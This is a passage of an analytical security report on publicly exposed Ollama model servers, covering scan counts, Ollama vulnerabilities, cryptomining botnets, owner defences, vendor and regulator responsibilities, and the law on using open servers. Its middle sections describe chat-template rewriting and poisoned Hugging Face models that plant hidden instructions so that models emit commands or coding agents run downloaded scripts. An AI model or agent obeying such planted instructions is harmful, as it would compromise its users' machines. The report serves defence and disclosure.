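The 54.8% figure could be too low, because intruders can delete their entries and visitors who only ask questions leave none. It could also be too high, because decoys accumulate traces that nobody removes, and the published summaries don't make clear how many decoys the scan included.

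The 55 servers with coded file paths are more worrying. The paths led to password files, environment variables (settings that often contain secret keys) and configuration files for Amazon's cloud. Ransomfeed adds that some pointed to places where an intruder could install a program that keeps restarting. A researcher might use a password file to demonstrate a flaw, but has less reason to look for ways to stay on the machine.

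These names record attempts, and Rapid7 did not establish that any succeeded. It still advises owners to treat a server as compromised if the list contains an entry they can't explain. That is sensible, because owners can't tell from the list whether an attempt succeeded.

### Why a replaced model matters

An application that uses Ollama selects a model by name. If a stranger replaces the model but keeps the name, the application continues to run as before, and its users have no reason to think anything has changed.

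Rapid7's scan would probably have missed such a replacement, because it looked for suspicious names. Ollama's list also gives a fingerprint computed from each model's contents, which a later scan could compare with those in Ollama's library. This comparison would also flag models that owners had customised, but it could at least show how many servers needed a closer look.

An intruder can change a model's behavior without training a new one by rewriting its chat template, a short script that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages before the model receives them. Oasis Security, a security company, discovered that a malicious web page could rewrite this template through Nvidia's NemoClaw to plant instructions. Cross (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* that the agent software relying on the model would not see these instructions. A stranger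 can alter the template directly on a server that is already open to the internet.

People who trust the model's answers are at risk. A shop's chatbot could give customers a fraudster's telephone number, a health chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, and a coding assistant could add a security flaw to every program it helps write. The model can still answer everything else correctly, so occasional checks might miss the change.

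Cornelißen reports that 28% of the open servers also had embedding models, and that Rapid7 suspects many of these servers work with internal documents. If an intruder replaced the chat model, the new model could misreport what those documents contain. It wouldn't send them to the intruder by itself, because it would still run on the owner's server and answer the owner's users.

Criminals have already put malicious templates into models that people download. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five such models, which the security company malspark found by scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets an intruder operate a computer from a distance.) All five were advertised as "uncensored" in their names or descriptions, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November.

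Two of the files had a Windows RAT attached after the model's weights. Their template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the RAT. The other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user's message included a common phrase. In both designs the model only writes text, and the attack succeeds if a person or an agent with command-line access acts on it.

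Malspark's headline counts the downloads as "victims", which is too strong. The two models with the attached RAT account for 1,946 of the downloads, but their template contained the triggering command only from 26 November, the day before the count. Earlier copies had the RAT but nothing to start it. Many people also run models in chat programs that can't execute commands. The case is good evidence that criminals are trying this method, but no known investigation has found a harmful template that an intruder planted on someone else's open server.

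### Two flaws in Ollama

The older of the two flaws is CVE-2024-37032, which the Wiz researchers who discovered it named Probllama. An attacker who gets Ollama to fetch a malicious model can use the flaw to read or overwrite files elsewhere on the machine, and can run programs there by overwriting the right file. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, released in May 2024. The attempts on the 55 servers resembled this method.

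CVE-2026-7482, or "Bleeding Llama", lets a stranger read parts of an Ollama server's memory without logging in. The security company Cyera found it, and Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1. The memory may contain other people's prompts, or passwords and keys that open other systems, but reading it doesn't give an intruder control of the machine.

ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), an official Thai warning from May, took its figure from Cyera. That figure is far higher than any published count of open Ollama servers, including the 175,108 that SentinelOne and Censys accumulated over nearly ten months. Some of the servers Cyera counted may also have been running a fixed version. The 300,000 is therefore a poor estimate of how many machines an attacker could have read from on any given day.

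#### How many servers remained unpatched

Nobody has published a count of open servers that are still vulnerable to either flaw, and Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers in its scan were running. Ollama returns its version number to any visitor, so a scan could provide that count without using a model.

In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the servers listed at least one cloud model. Ollama introduced cloud models in September 2025, long after version 0.1.34 fixed the 2024 flaw, so those servers probably have the fix. The other 1,600 or so might not, though many of their owners may simply never have tried a cloud model. This rough estimate could be wrong if strangers or decoys had given ordinary models names that look like cloud models.

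The share of vulnerable servers can fall even if hardly any owner updates an old one, because old servers go offline and people who set up new ones normally install the latest version. The Nankai University team found that only 0.4% to 2.9% of vulnerable addresses later upgraded, but half of the addresses in its study answered on five days or fewer. Servers that stay online for months are not replaced in this way, and they are also the most useful to an intruder.

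The same reasoning is less reassuring about Bleeding Llama. Its fix is much newer, so a server set up in 2025 and never updated is still vulnerable, even if it has cloud models.

Figures for n8n, the most common program in Censys's July 2026 count of exposed AI software, suggest that owners apply fixes slowly. Hinton reports that Censys could read the version on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and that 76% of those, or about 77,000, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. n8n is not a model server, and the 76% covers several flaws together, so it can't be used as an estimate for Ollama. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that most owners of Ollama servers installed the Bleeding Llama fix promptly.

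### Malware aimed at model servers

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, set up a decoy model server and captured an attempt to install a remote-control program on it. The program can run commands on the machine and installs software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. It limits the miner to half the processor's capacity, so the owner is less likely to notice, and takes the name of a normal part of the Linux operating system. A scheduled task checks the miner every 15 minutes and restarts the malware if the miner has stopped.

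The infected machines pass messages among themselves and have no central server, so a defender can't cut them off by blocking one address. Akamai learned all this by analysing the program, and that analysis is good evidence of what the program does once it is running.

The capture is much weaker evidence that the program can get onto a real Ollama server. The attacker asked the model to download and run an installer, and also tried to create a custom model containing a command. A plain Ollama server would only answer the request with text. Akamai does not name a flaw that would make it do more, or report a real victim. Like the mining script that Symantec's decoy captured, the request may have come from someone who hoped the model had access to a command line.

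The damage such a program could do also depends on the account Ollama runs under, because, as Akamai notes, the malware's commands run with that account's rights. The standard Linux installation runs Ollama under its own account without administrator rights, which would limit an intruder to part of the machine. The malware tries to add its restart task to the administrator's schedule, which should fail under such an account. In a Docker container, Ollama usually has administrator rights, but only inside the container.

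#### The PoeLLM botnet

*PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that PoeLLM had compromised more than 3,400 servers by October. Its name comes from a poem on GitHub. Infected machines use four words in the poem to find the address of the server that gives them orders. The operators have changed these words 11 times to move the botnet to new servers.

Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the network company Lumen, has tracked the campaign since April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, PoeLLM installs mining software and then uses the infected servers to scan for and attack others. The clearest link among the first 900 victims was contact with a Russian cryptocurrency-mining service. The criminals are running their own programs on these servers, so they control the machines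 in the full sense.

It is unclear how many of the victims were model servers. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, describes them as mostly AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Tom's Hardware reports more cautiously that most of them "look to be running" vulnerable versions of such software. Most of 3,400 means more than 1,700 servers, but none of this coverage gives separate figures for LiteLLM and Ollama.

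LiteLLM is a gateway, which a company can use without running its own model. The attackers most likely got into the LiteLLM servers through a flaw that LiteLLM's developers had fixed in April. Some victims with Ollama may have had both programs on one machine, in which case the attackers could have got in through LiteLLM instead. PoeLLM is therefore strong evidence that criminals take over AI servers, but it doesn't establish that they took over any through an open Ollama endpoint.

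#### A miner disguised as a model

A related program links model downloads more directly to control of the machine. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) presents an analysis by Anthropic's Claude, working as an agent, of a file from the research group MalwareHunterTeam. The file is a Linux backdoor that keeps other malware running and can restart itself in five ways after a reboot. Like PoeLLM, it reads its server's address from a short poem, first on GitHub and later on the text-sharing site Pastebin. This suggests that PoeLLM's operators wrote the backdoor, though others could have copied the method.

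Versions of the backdoor that appeared from mid-November can pose as a source of models. When an open Ollama server fetches one of the fake models, the download places mining software outside the models folder. The intruder can then run a program on the server, not just change its models, without needing any tool the owner has connected. This closely resembles the effect of CVE-2024-37032. If the backdoor relies on that flaw, servers running Ollama 0.1.34 or later are safe from this attack.

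The backdoor also protects a second program that removes rival miners, gives the operator a permanent way to log in, and scans the local network. If the owner runs Ollama at home, other computers in the house could also be at risk.

Claude's analysis shows what the program can do but not how many Ollama servers it has infected. Rapid7's scan can't provide that number because it took place on 10 November, before these versions appeared. However, the 1,817 servers that had fetched models from bare addresses show that many open servers will download from any address a stranger gives them.

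### Whether a shared model format is the weak point

SentinelOne calls the exposed servers a "monoculture", like a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. In the January study, 48% of the hosts, or about 84,000 addresses, had models in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M. SentinelOne argues that if someone found a flaw in how models in this format process certain text, owners would face "a synchronized, ecosystem-wide exposure" instead of separate incidents.

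The argument combines two possible kinds of flaw. One is a flaw in a model's behaviour, where a particular string of text could make it ignore its instructions or produce nonsense. Models that share a storage format would not necessarily share such a flaw. A Llama model and a Qwen model in Q4_K_M have different weights and split text into different pieces, so a string that confuses one may not affect the other. The number of hosts with the same model would measure this risk better than the 48%.

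A behavioural flaw would also add little to what strangers can already do on an open server, where they can give the model any instructions or replace it. It would matter more on closed servers that pass outside text, such as incoming emails, to a model. SentinelOne's concern is strongest on repairs, because updating Ollama doesn't replace models already downloaded, so every owner would have to fetch a corrected version.

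The other possibility is a mistake in the code that reads the format. That code is part of the server software, and all 175,108 hosts in the study ran Ollama. The software is therefore a larger monoculture than any format, although the hosts do not all run the same version.

Both documented flaws are in this shared software. Bleeding Llama comes closest to SentinelOne's prediction, because the mistake is in the code that reads GGUF, the usual file format for Q4_K_M models. But the attacker supplies the file, so the server is vulnerable whichever models its owner has chosen. The owner can protect against this flaw by installing version 0.17.1, but not by replacing every Q4_K_M model with a 16-bit one.

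The malicious files on Hugging Face were dangerous because of their templates and the attached program, not because of how they stored the weights. As of early December 2026, no known attack on exposed servers depends on Q4_K_M itself.

The evidence better supports SentinelOne's broader point that widely shared software lets one mistake affect many owners. If Lumen is right about how PoeLLM entered the LiteLLM servers, a single flaw gave one group a way into many of them. The fix for that flaw had been available for about six months when Lumen's findings appeared.

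## Who can close open servers, and who answers for misuse

The owner of an open model server can close it in a few minutes but may not know that it is open. Companies and public agencies that scan the internet can find these servers, but most can only send a warning. Ollama's makers and the model developers could influence far more machines than any one owner, though mainly by changing what people install in the future.

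### What owners can do

An owner who uses the model only on the computer that runs it can keep Ollama on its default local address. Internet scans then can't find the server, which stops an attack at its first step.

If Ollama runs in a Docker container, the owner may think that a firewall already blocks outside access. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains why the common Linux firewall ufw may have no effect. Linux sorts arriving packets of data by destination before it applies most firewall rules, and ufw adds its rules to the list for packets addressed to the computer itself. A container has a separate private address, so when the owner publishes a port, Docker redirects packets arriving there to the container's address. The computer then handles them as traffic for another machine, and they never reach ufw's list. Strangers can therefore use the model through port 11434 even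 when the owner has an active ufw rule to block that port.

Publishing the port only to 127.0.0.1 solves this. Docker warns that in versions before 28.0.0, machines on the same local network could still reach the port, so the owner should also update Docker. An owner with many containers can make 127.0.0.1 the default for all of them. A firewall outside the computer, such as a cloud provider's, also works because it discards packets before they reach Docker.

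Owners who need remote access can use a private network, a VPN or a proxy with a login. LeakIX points out that a login also protects against flaws nobody has found yet. An attacker must get past the login before trying a new flaw in Ollama, which anyone on the internet could otherwise do as soon as the flaw becomes known.

Limiting a server's outgoing connections reduces the harm a stranger can do after getting in. Cornelißen advises owners to let the server contact only the model libraries it needs. A stranger could still query the models already there, but couldn't make the server download a poisoned model or a disguised mining program from an unknown address. Owners who use only local models can also turn off Ollama's cloud features with one setting, which prevents strangers from using a paid account through the server.

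Updates close the known routes from the endpoint to the rest of the machine. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the Mac and Windows versions download updates automatically, but on Linux the owner has to run the installation script again. Most rented servers run Linux, which may be one reason why so few exposed servers get updates. In a partial count from February 2026, LeakIX found that about 1,000 of 12,269 open servers, or 8%, still ran a version with the 2024 flaw Probllama, 21 months after the fix.

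| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Local address only | Discovery by internet scans, and direct use by strangers | Attacks through other software on the machine, such as a web browser |
| Login through a proxy or VPN | Listing, using and changing the models | Access with a stolen login |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Downloads from a stranger's address | Use of the models already on the server |
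| Cloud features off | Use of the owner's cloud account through the server | Use of local models |
| Updates | Known flaws that expose files or give control of the machine | Everything that Ollama allows any visitor to do |
| Checks of the model list | Nothing, but they can reveal an intruder | Visits that left no entry |

These measures protect the endpoint, where requests come in. Mondoo, a security company, notes that they don't cover two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, because an attacker would exploit those by tampering with the reply Ollama receives when it checks for a new version.

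Cornelißen suggests checking whether a server is open by trying to read its model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. A server that doesn't reply on the usual port may still be reachable through another port, a tunnel or an address in IPv6, the newer internet numbering system. Rented servers that someone set up for a quick test and forgot are also worth checking.

If the list contains a model that nobody on the team can explain, the owner needs to do more than delete it. Cornelißen advises disconnecting the server, saving the list and logs as evidence, and using a clean device to replace every password and key that was within reach. The owner should then revoke the server's key to Ollama's cloud, rebuild the machine and check any connected document systems. A stolen key can still work after the server is gone. According to Ollama's documentation, for example,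 API keys for its cloud never expire. If the intrusion exposed personal data, European law may require the owner to report the breach within 72 hours of learning of it.

### Cloud companies

Cloud companies can act without the owner's cooperation. SentinelOne notes that they can disable a server, revoke its credentials or block traffic to it. In LeakIX's February count, four companies hosted a third of the open servers and could have closed all the ones they hosted.

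SentinelOne writes that these powers often don't exist for home networks and small virtual servers. This is true of homes, but a small hosting company can switch off a machine it rents out, just as Amazon can. It is more likely to lack the staff to investigate complaints or to be unwilling to upset a paying customer.

Even a well-staffed hosting company would have trouble deciding which servers to switch off, because an open one might have been exposed by mistake, or it might be a university's public service or run a shop's chatbot. The company could instead block Ollama's usual port for new customers until they ask to have it opened, much as many cloud companies restrict outgoing email to discourage spam. That would prevent many accidental exposures but not all, since some servers use other ports.

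### Internet providers and national response teams

An internet provider knows which customer had a given IP address at a particular time, so it can contact the owner of a home server. It can also block traffic to the server, but it can't add a login or install an update on a customer's computer.

SentinelOne argues that security teams often can't identify who is responsible for a server, and describes nearly one-fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. These are the hosts whose network type the researchers' data didn't identify. Their addresses still belong to registered networks, whose operators may know the customers. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many owners a warning could never reach.

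In Germany, CERT-Bund, the response team of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), sends such warnings automatically. It reports exposed and infected machines to the abuse contact registered for the network. BSI says it uses this contact because it is the only one that software can look up automatically. If the network belongs to a provider, CERT-Bund asks the provider to inform its customers, so the machine's owner gets the warning only if the provider passes it on.

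Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the whole internet every day, does similar work internationally. Its *Network Reporting* offers network owners free reports on their exposed systems. These are useful to a company or university that signs up, but a person with one computer at home is unlikely to do so.

No known notification campaign has reported how many owners of open Ollama servers it reached, or how many of them closed their servers. CERT-Bund has publicised counts of other exposed systems. For example, heise online's *BSI warns of many vulnerable VMware ESXi servers in the network* describes a public warning about some 2,500 German machines that run virtual servers. CERT-Bund could use such a count as a baseline for measuring a campaign if it repeated the count after sending its reports.

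China's national vulnerability database, run by the response team CNCERT, has had an entry for Ollama's missing login since early 2025. The security company NSFOCUS publicised the entry that March in *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* (2025) and wrote that the problem was already "in use", apparently meaning by attackers. The monthly figures in the SentinelOne and Censys study begin in the same month. According to the Reuters story in Carrier Management, about 30% of the hosts in that study were in China, which comes to some 52,500 addresses over the whole period. Many servers clearly stayed open after the Chinese warning, but without a comparable count from before it, nobody can say how many were closed in response.

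Between LeakIX's scan in February 2026 and Rapid7's in November, the number of open servers fell by 40% in the United States and 34% in China, but by only 4% in Germany, from 1,364 to 1,306. The companies used different methods, so these changes may not be real. The counts give no sign that Germany's reporting system closed servers faster than other countries did, and it isn't clear whether CERT-Bund reports open Ollama servers at all.

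Other teams have issued general advice. In May 2026, ThaiCERT urged administrators to check whether outsiders could reach their Ollama servers and whether passwords or other secrets might already have leaked. A public notice doesn't require finding each owner, but it doesn't reach people who don't follow security news.

Notification also takes time, and many servers are open for only a few days, so they may have gone offline or changed address by the time a provider forwards a letter. Response teams would probably achieve more by focusing on the roughly 5,000 capable hosts in the January study that were reachable most of the time. Their owners are easier to find, and these machines are the most useful to a criminal.

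Authorities sometimes do more than notify server owners, usually with a court's permission. In April 2021, a US court let the FBI delete back doors that intruders had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The FBI did not repair the flaw the intruders had used, so the owners still had to install the update. No operation of this kind is known for open model servers, where an agency would have to change a setting that some owners chose deliberately.

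### What Ollama's makers have done

Ollama's makers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment in January, according to Carrier Management. They had still not added a login by late November 2026, when Ollama's documentation stated that the local interface "does not require authentication".

There is also no sign of a warning for owners whose servers are exposed. Kandar (2025), in *Disclosure of Critical Vulnerability in Ollama AI Model Server*, complained that the program gave none and reported the problem to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* lists five numbered versions between 29 October and 21 November 2026. They brought new models, faster processing and better connections to coding assistants, but no login or exposure warning is listed.

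Ollama versions newer than 0.12.3 still have no login for the local interface. Their owners might think Ollama has fixed this, because OpenCVE, which tracks publicly registered software flaws, lists the missing login as a critical flaw in versions up to 0.12.3. That limit probably reflects only the latest version the reporter examined. The entry also includes the note "No solution given by the vendor."

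Ollama's founder has argued that proxies should handle logins, so the missing login is a deliberate design choice. LeakIX replies that a single setting and about 20 lines of code would be enough to add one. An optional password would be more convenient for owners who already know they need one, but it wouldn't help someone who copies a command from the documentation without realising that it opens the model to the internet.

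A stricter default would help those people. Ollama could refuse outside connections until the owner sets a password, much as the database program Redis does. This would break existing set-ups, such as smart homes that connect to Ollama without a password, until their owners changed them.

Containers make it harder to design a warning. Ollama running in a container has to accept connections from outside it to be useful, and it can't easily tell whether the owner has published its port to one computer or to everyone. A warning triggered by the listening address would appear in both cases. Ollama's makers could avoid much of the problem by adding ten characters, the local address and a colon, to the standard Docker command in their documentation. People who want network access would have to remove them.

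Some security researchers have also had trouble reaching the project. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* describes how the security company Striga reported the two Windows updater flaws in late January 2026. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running programs on someone else's machine.) Striga received no reply from Ollama's official security address. It then received one acknowledgement from a maintainer's personal address, but no further reply.

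After five weeks Poland's national response team took over, and it published the flaws on 29 April (CERT Polska, 2026). According to the record in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, the maintainers "didn't respond with the details". Ollama 0.23.0 later came out without a fix, and Striga's co-founder advised Windows users to turn off automatic downloads of updates. Users who do this have to install updates by hand to get other fixes, such as the one for Bleeding Llama. Ollama's makers have acted on other reports, fixing both Bleeding Llama and Probllama.

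### Model developers and the "governance inversion"

SentinelOne describes the exposed servers as a "governance inversion". Responsibility for the machines is spread across the thousands of separate owners who run them, but everyone depends on decisions that a few model developers make before release. According to SentinelOne, traditional technology rules assume the reverse, with a few operators running systems whose parts come from many suppliers.

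The description fits the data well, since three model families dominated the exposed hosts. But developers don't control the hosts that depend on their models. Meta had the most influence over Llama before releasing it, and it cannot close a port on someone else's computer.

Reliance on Ollama matters more to the problem of open servers than reliance on particular models. The software and its settings determine who can connect, so a hospital's Llama model is no easier to reach from the internet than its Gemma model. SentinelOne and Censys scanned only for Ollama, so their study can't show how much of the wider problem it accounts for. Still, a change to Ollama's defaults would affect new servers whichever model they ran.

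Rachel Adams, founder and head of the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters, in a story Carrier Management carried in full, that responsibility is shared once a developer releases an open model. She said developers aren't responsible for every later misuse, much of which is hard to anticipate, but still have "an important duty of care to anticipate foreseeable harms", document risks, and provide tools and guidance for reducing them. She thought this especially important because some countries have much less capacity to enforce rules than others.

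In Adams's view, Meta is not responsible for every phishing email that someone writes with Llama, but a developer still has responsibilities after it uploads the weights. After the January warning, developers can hardly claim that they could not foresee open servers. They could, for example, publish instructions for keeping servers closed with their models, or offer a way to report misuse.

Meta's reply partly meets this standard, since its Llama Protection tools and guide to responsible use are the kind of help Adams asks for. But the company's spokesperson declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for later misuse or about how people might report concerns. The reporting question matters more in practice, because a researcher who finds a harmful Llama-based service needs to know whom to tell.

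Microsoft gave a fuller answer. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team that tests its AI for weaknesses, said open models "play an important role" but that criminals can misuse them if developers release them without suitable safeguards. He said Microsoft's checks before release cover the risks of "internet-exposed, self-hosted, and tool-calling scenarios", and that the company watches for new kinds of misuse afterward. Testing a model before release cannot stop someone from retraining it later, as researchers did with Microsoft's Phi-4 to write the emails in the Braunschweig phishing experiment.

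Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions. The story does not mention Alibaba, although its Qwen models were the second most common on the exposed hosts.

SentinelOne does not argue against publishing weights. It says the features that make open models hard to govern also "enable research, innovation, and deployment flexibility" that hosted services can't match. Much of the evidence about misuse depends on open weights. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI team could test how easily a model's refusals can be removed only because it could alter the models, and other researchers can repeat its work on the same weights. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers and a small company adapt a model without another firm's permission.

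None of these benefits requires an endpoint that strangers can use. A hospital can put its model behind a login and keep all of them, but it could lose the model altogether if developers stopped publishing weights. Open servers are therefore a poor reason to restrict releases. A better case for restriction would have to concern harms that people can cause with a model on their own computer, such as getting help with biological weapons.

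SentinelOne recommends monitoring models after release, creating ways to report flaws in them, and planning joint responses to large-scale misuse. Developers could check public websites for altered copies of their models, but they couldn't see what people do with private copies. SentinelOne doesn't explain who would pay for the work or have the authority to act.

### Whether using an open server is a crime

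Countries disagree on whether a computer needs some protection before access to it becomes a crime, and no known court decision concerns an open model server. Clark of Sysdig nonetheless said that using someone else's open server is illegal, whatever the purpose.

The United Kingdom's law is comparatively strict. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone commits an offence by intentionally using a program on a computer when they know they have no permission, even if the computer has no password or other barrier. The prosecution would still have to prove what the visitor knew. Someone who followed a link to a "free" chatbot could plausibly claim to have thought it was public, but that claim would be much less believable from someone who had scanned the internet and spread requests over hundreds of strangers' machines.

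In Germany, section 202a of the criminal code covers access to data only if the data has special protection and the intruder overcomes it. A server with no login probably has no such protection. In 2010 a regional court in Wuppertal used similar reasoning when it held that using a stranger's unsecured Wi-Fi was not a crime. Section 303a covers unlawfully deleting or altering data, even if nothing protected the data. A visitor who asks an open model to write a poem may therefore commit no offence under these sections, but one who deletes the model probably does.

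American law is harder to predict. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization", a phrase the Act does not define. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A federal appeals court applied this idea in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) and concluded that the phrase probably does not cover web pages that anyone can view without a password.

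A defendant could argue that an open Ollama server is just as public as a LinkedIn profile, and a court might agree. The court could also accept a prosecutor's answer that LinkedIn's users chose to publish their profiles while the server's owner made a mistake, and that running a model uses someone else's resources in a way that reading a page does not.

The Act also has a fraud provision, but it doesn't apply if the person obtains only the use of the computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. At the token prices assumed earlier, an exposed host running nonstop would produce about $156 worth of text in a year. Renting the machine would cost more, and the rent for a server with a good graphics card could exceed the limit. Deliberate damage, such as deleting models, falls under a separate provision without this exception.

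These uncertainties matter most when someone has only taken computing power, because phishing, password theft and break-ins are crimes wherever the model ran. The uncertainties also limit outsiders who want to help, since a researcher who closes someone's server without permission could break the same laws as an intruder. Lack of evidence may protect hijackers more than any gap in the law, because an owner without request logs can seldom show who used the model.

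### Criminals with models of their own

Even if every owner closed their server, criminals could still run downloaded models on their own computers, as the Russian network CopyCop apparently does. This is a strong objection to closing servers as a way to reduce spam, phishing and disinformation. Closures would probably have almost no effect on how many fraudulent emails people receive.

The objection is weaker for attack agents, which need far more computing power. An attacker who loses free servers has to buy hardware or pay for a service. A commercial service may detect the attack, and police can seize hardware the attacker owns. A determined group can accept the expense and the risk, but they may deter some of the less skilled people Symantec worries about.

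Owners have reason to close open servers even though criminals can generate text on their own computers. An intruder can use an open server to reach a company's cloud account or internal documents, replace its model, or install a cryptocurrency miner. Closing the endpoint takes the owner a few minutes and blocks the direct route to all of these.
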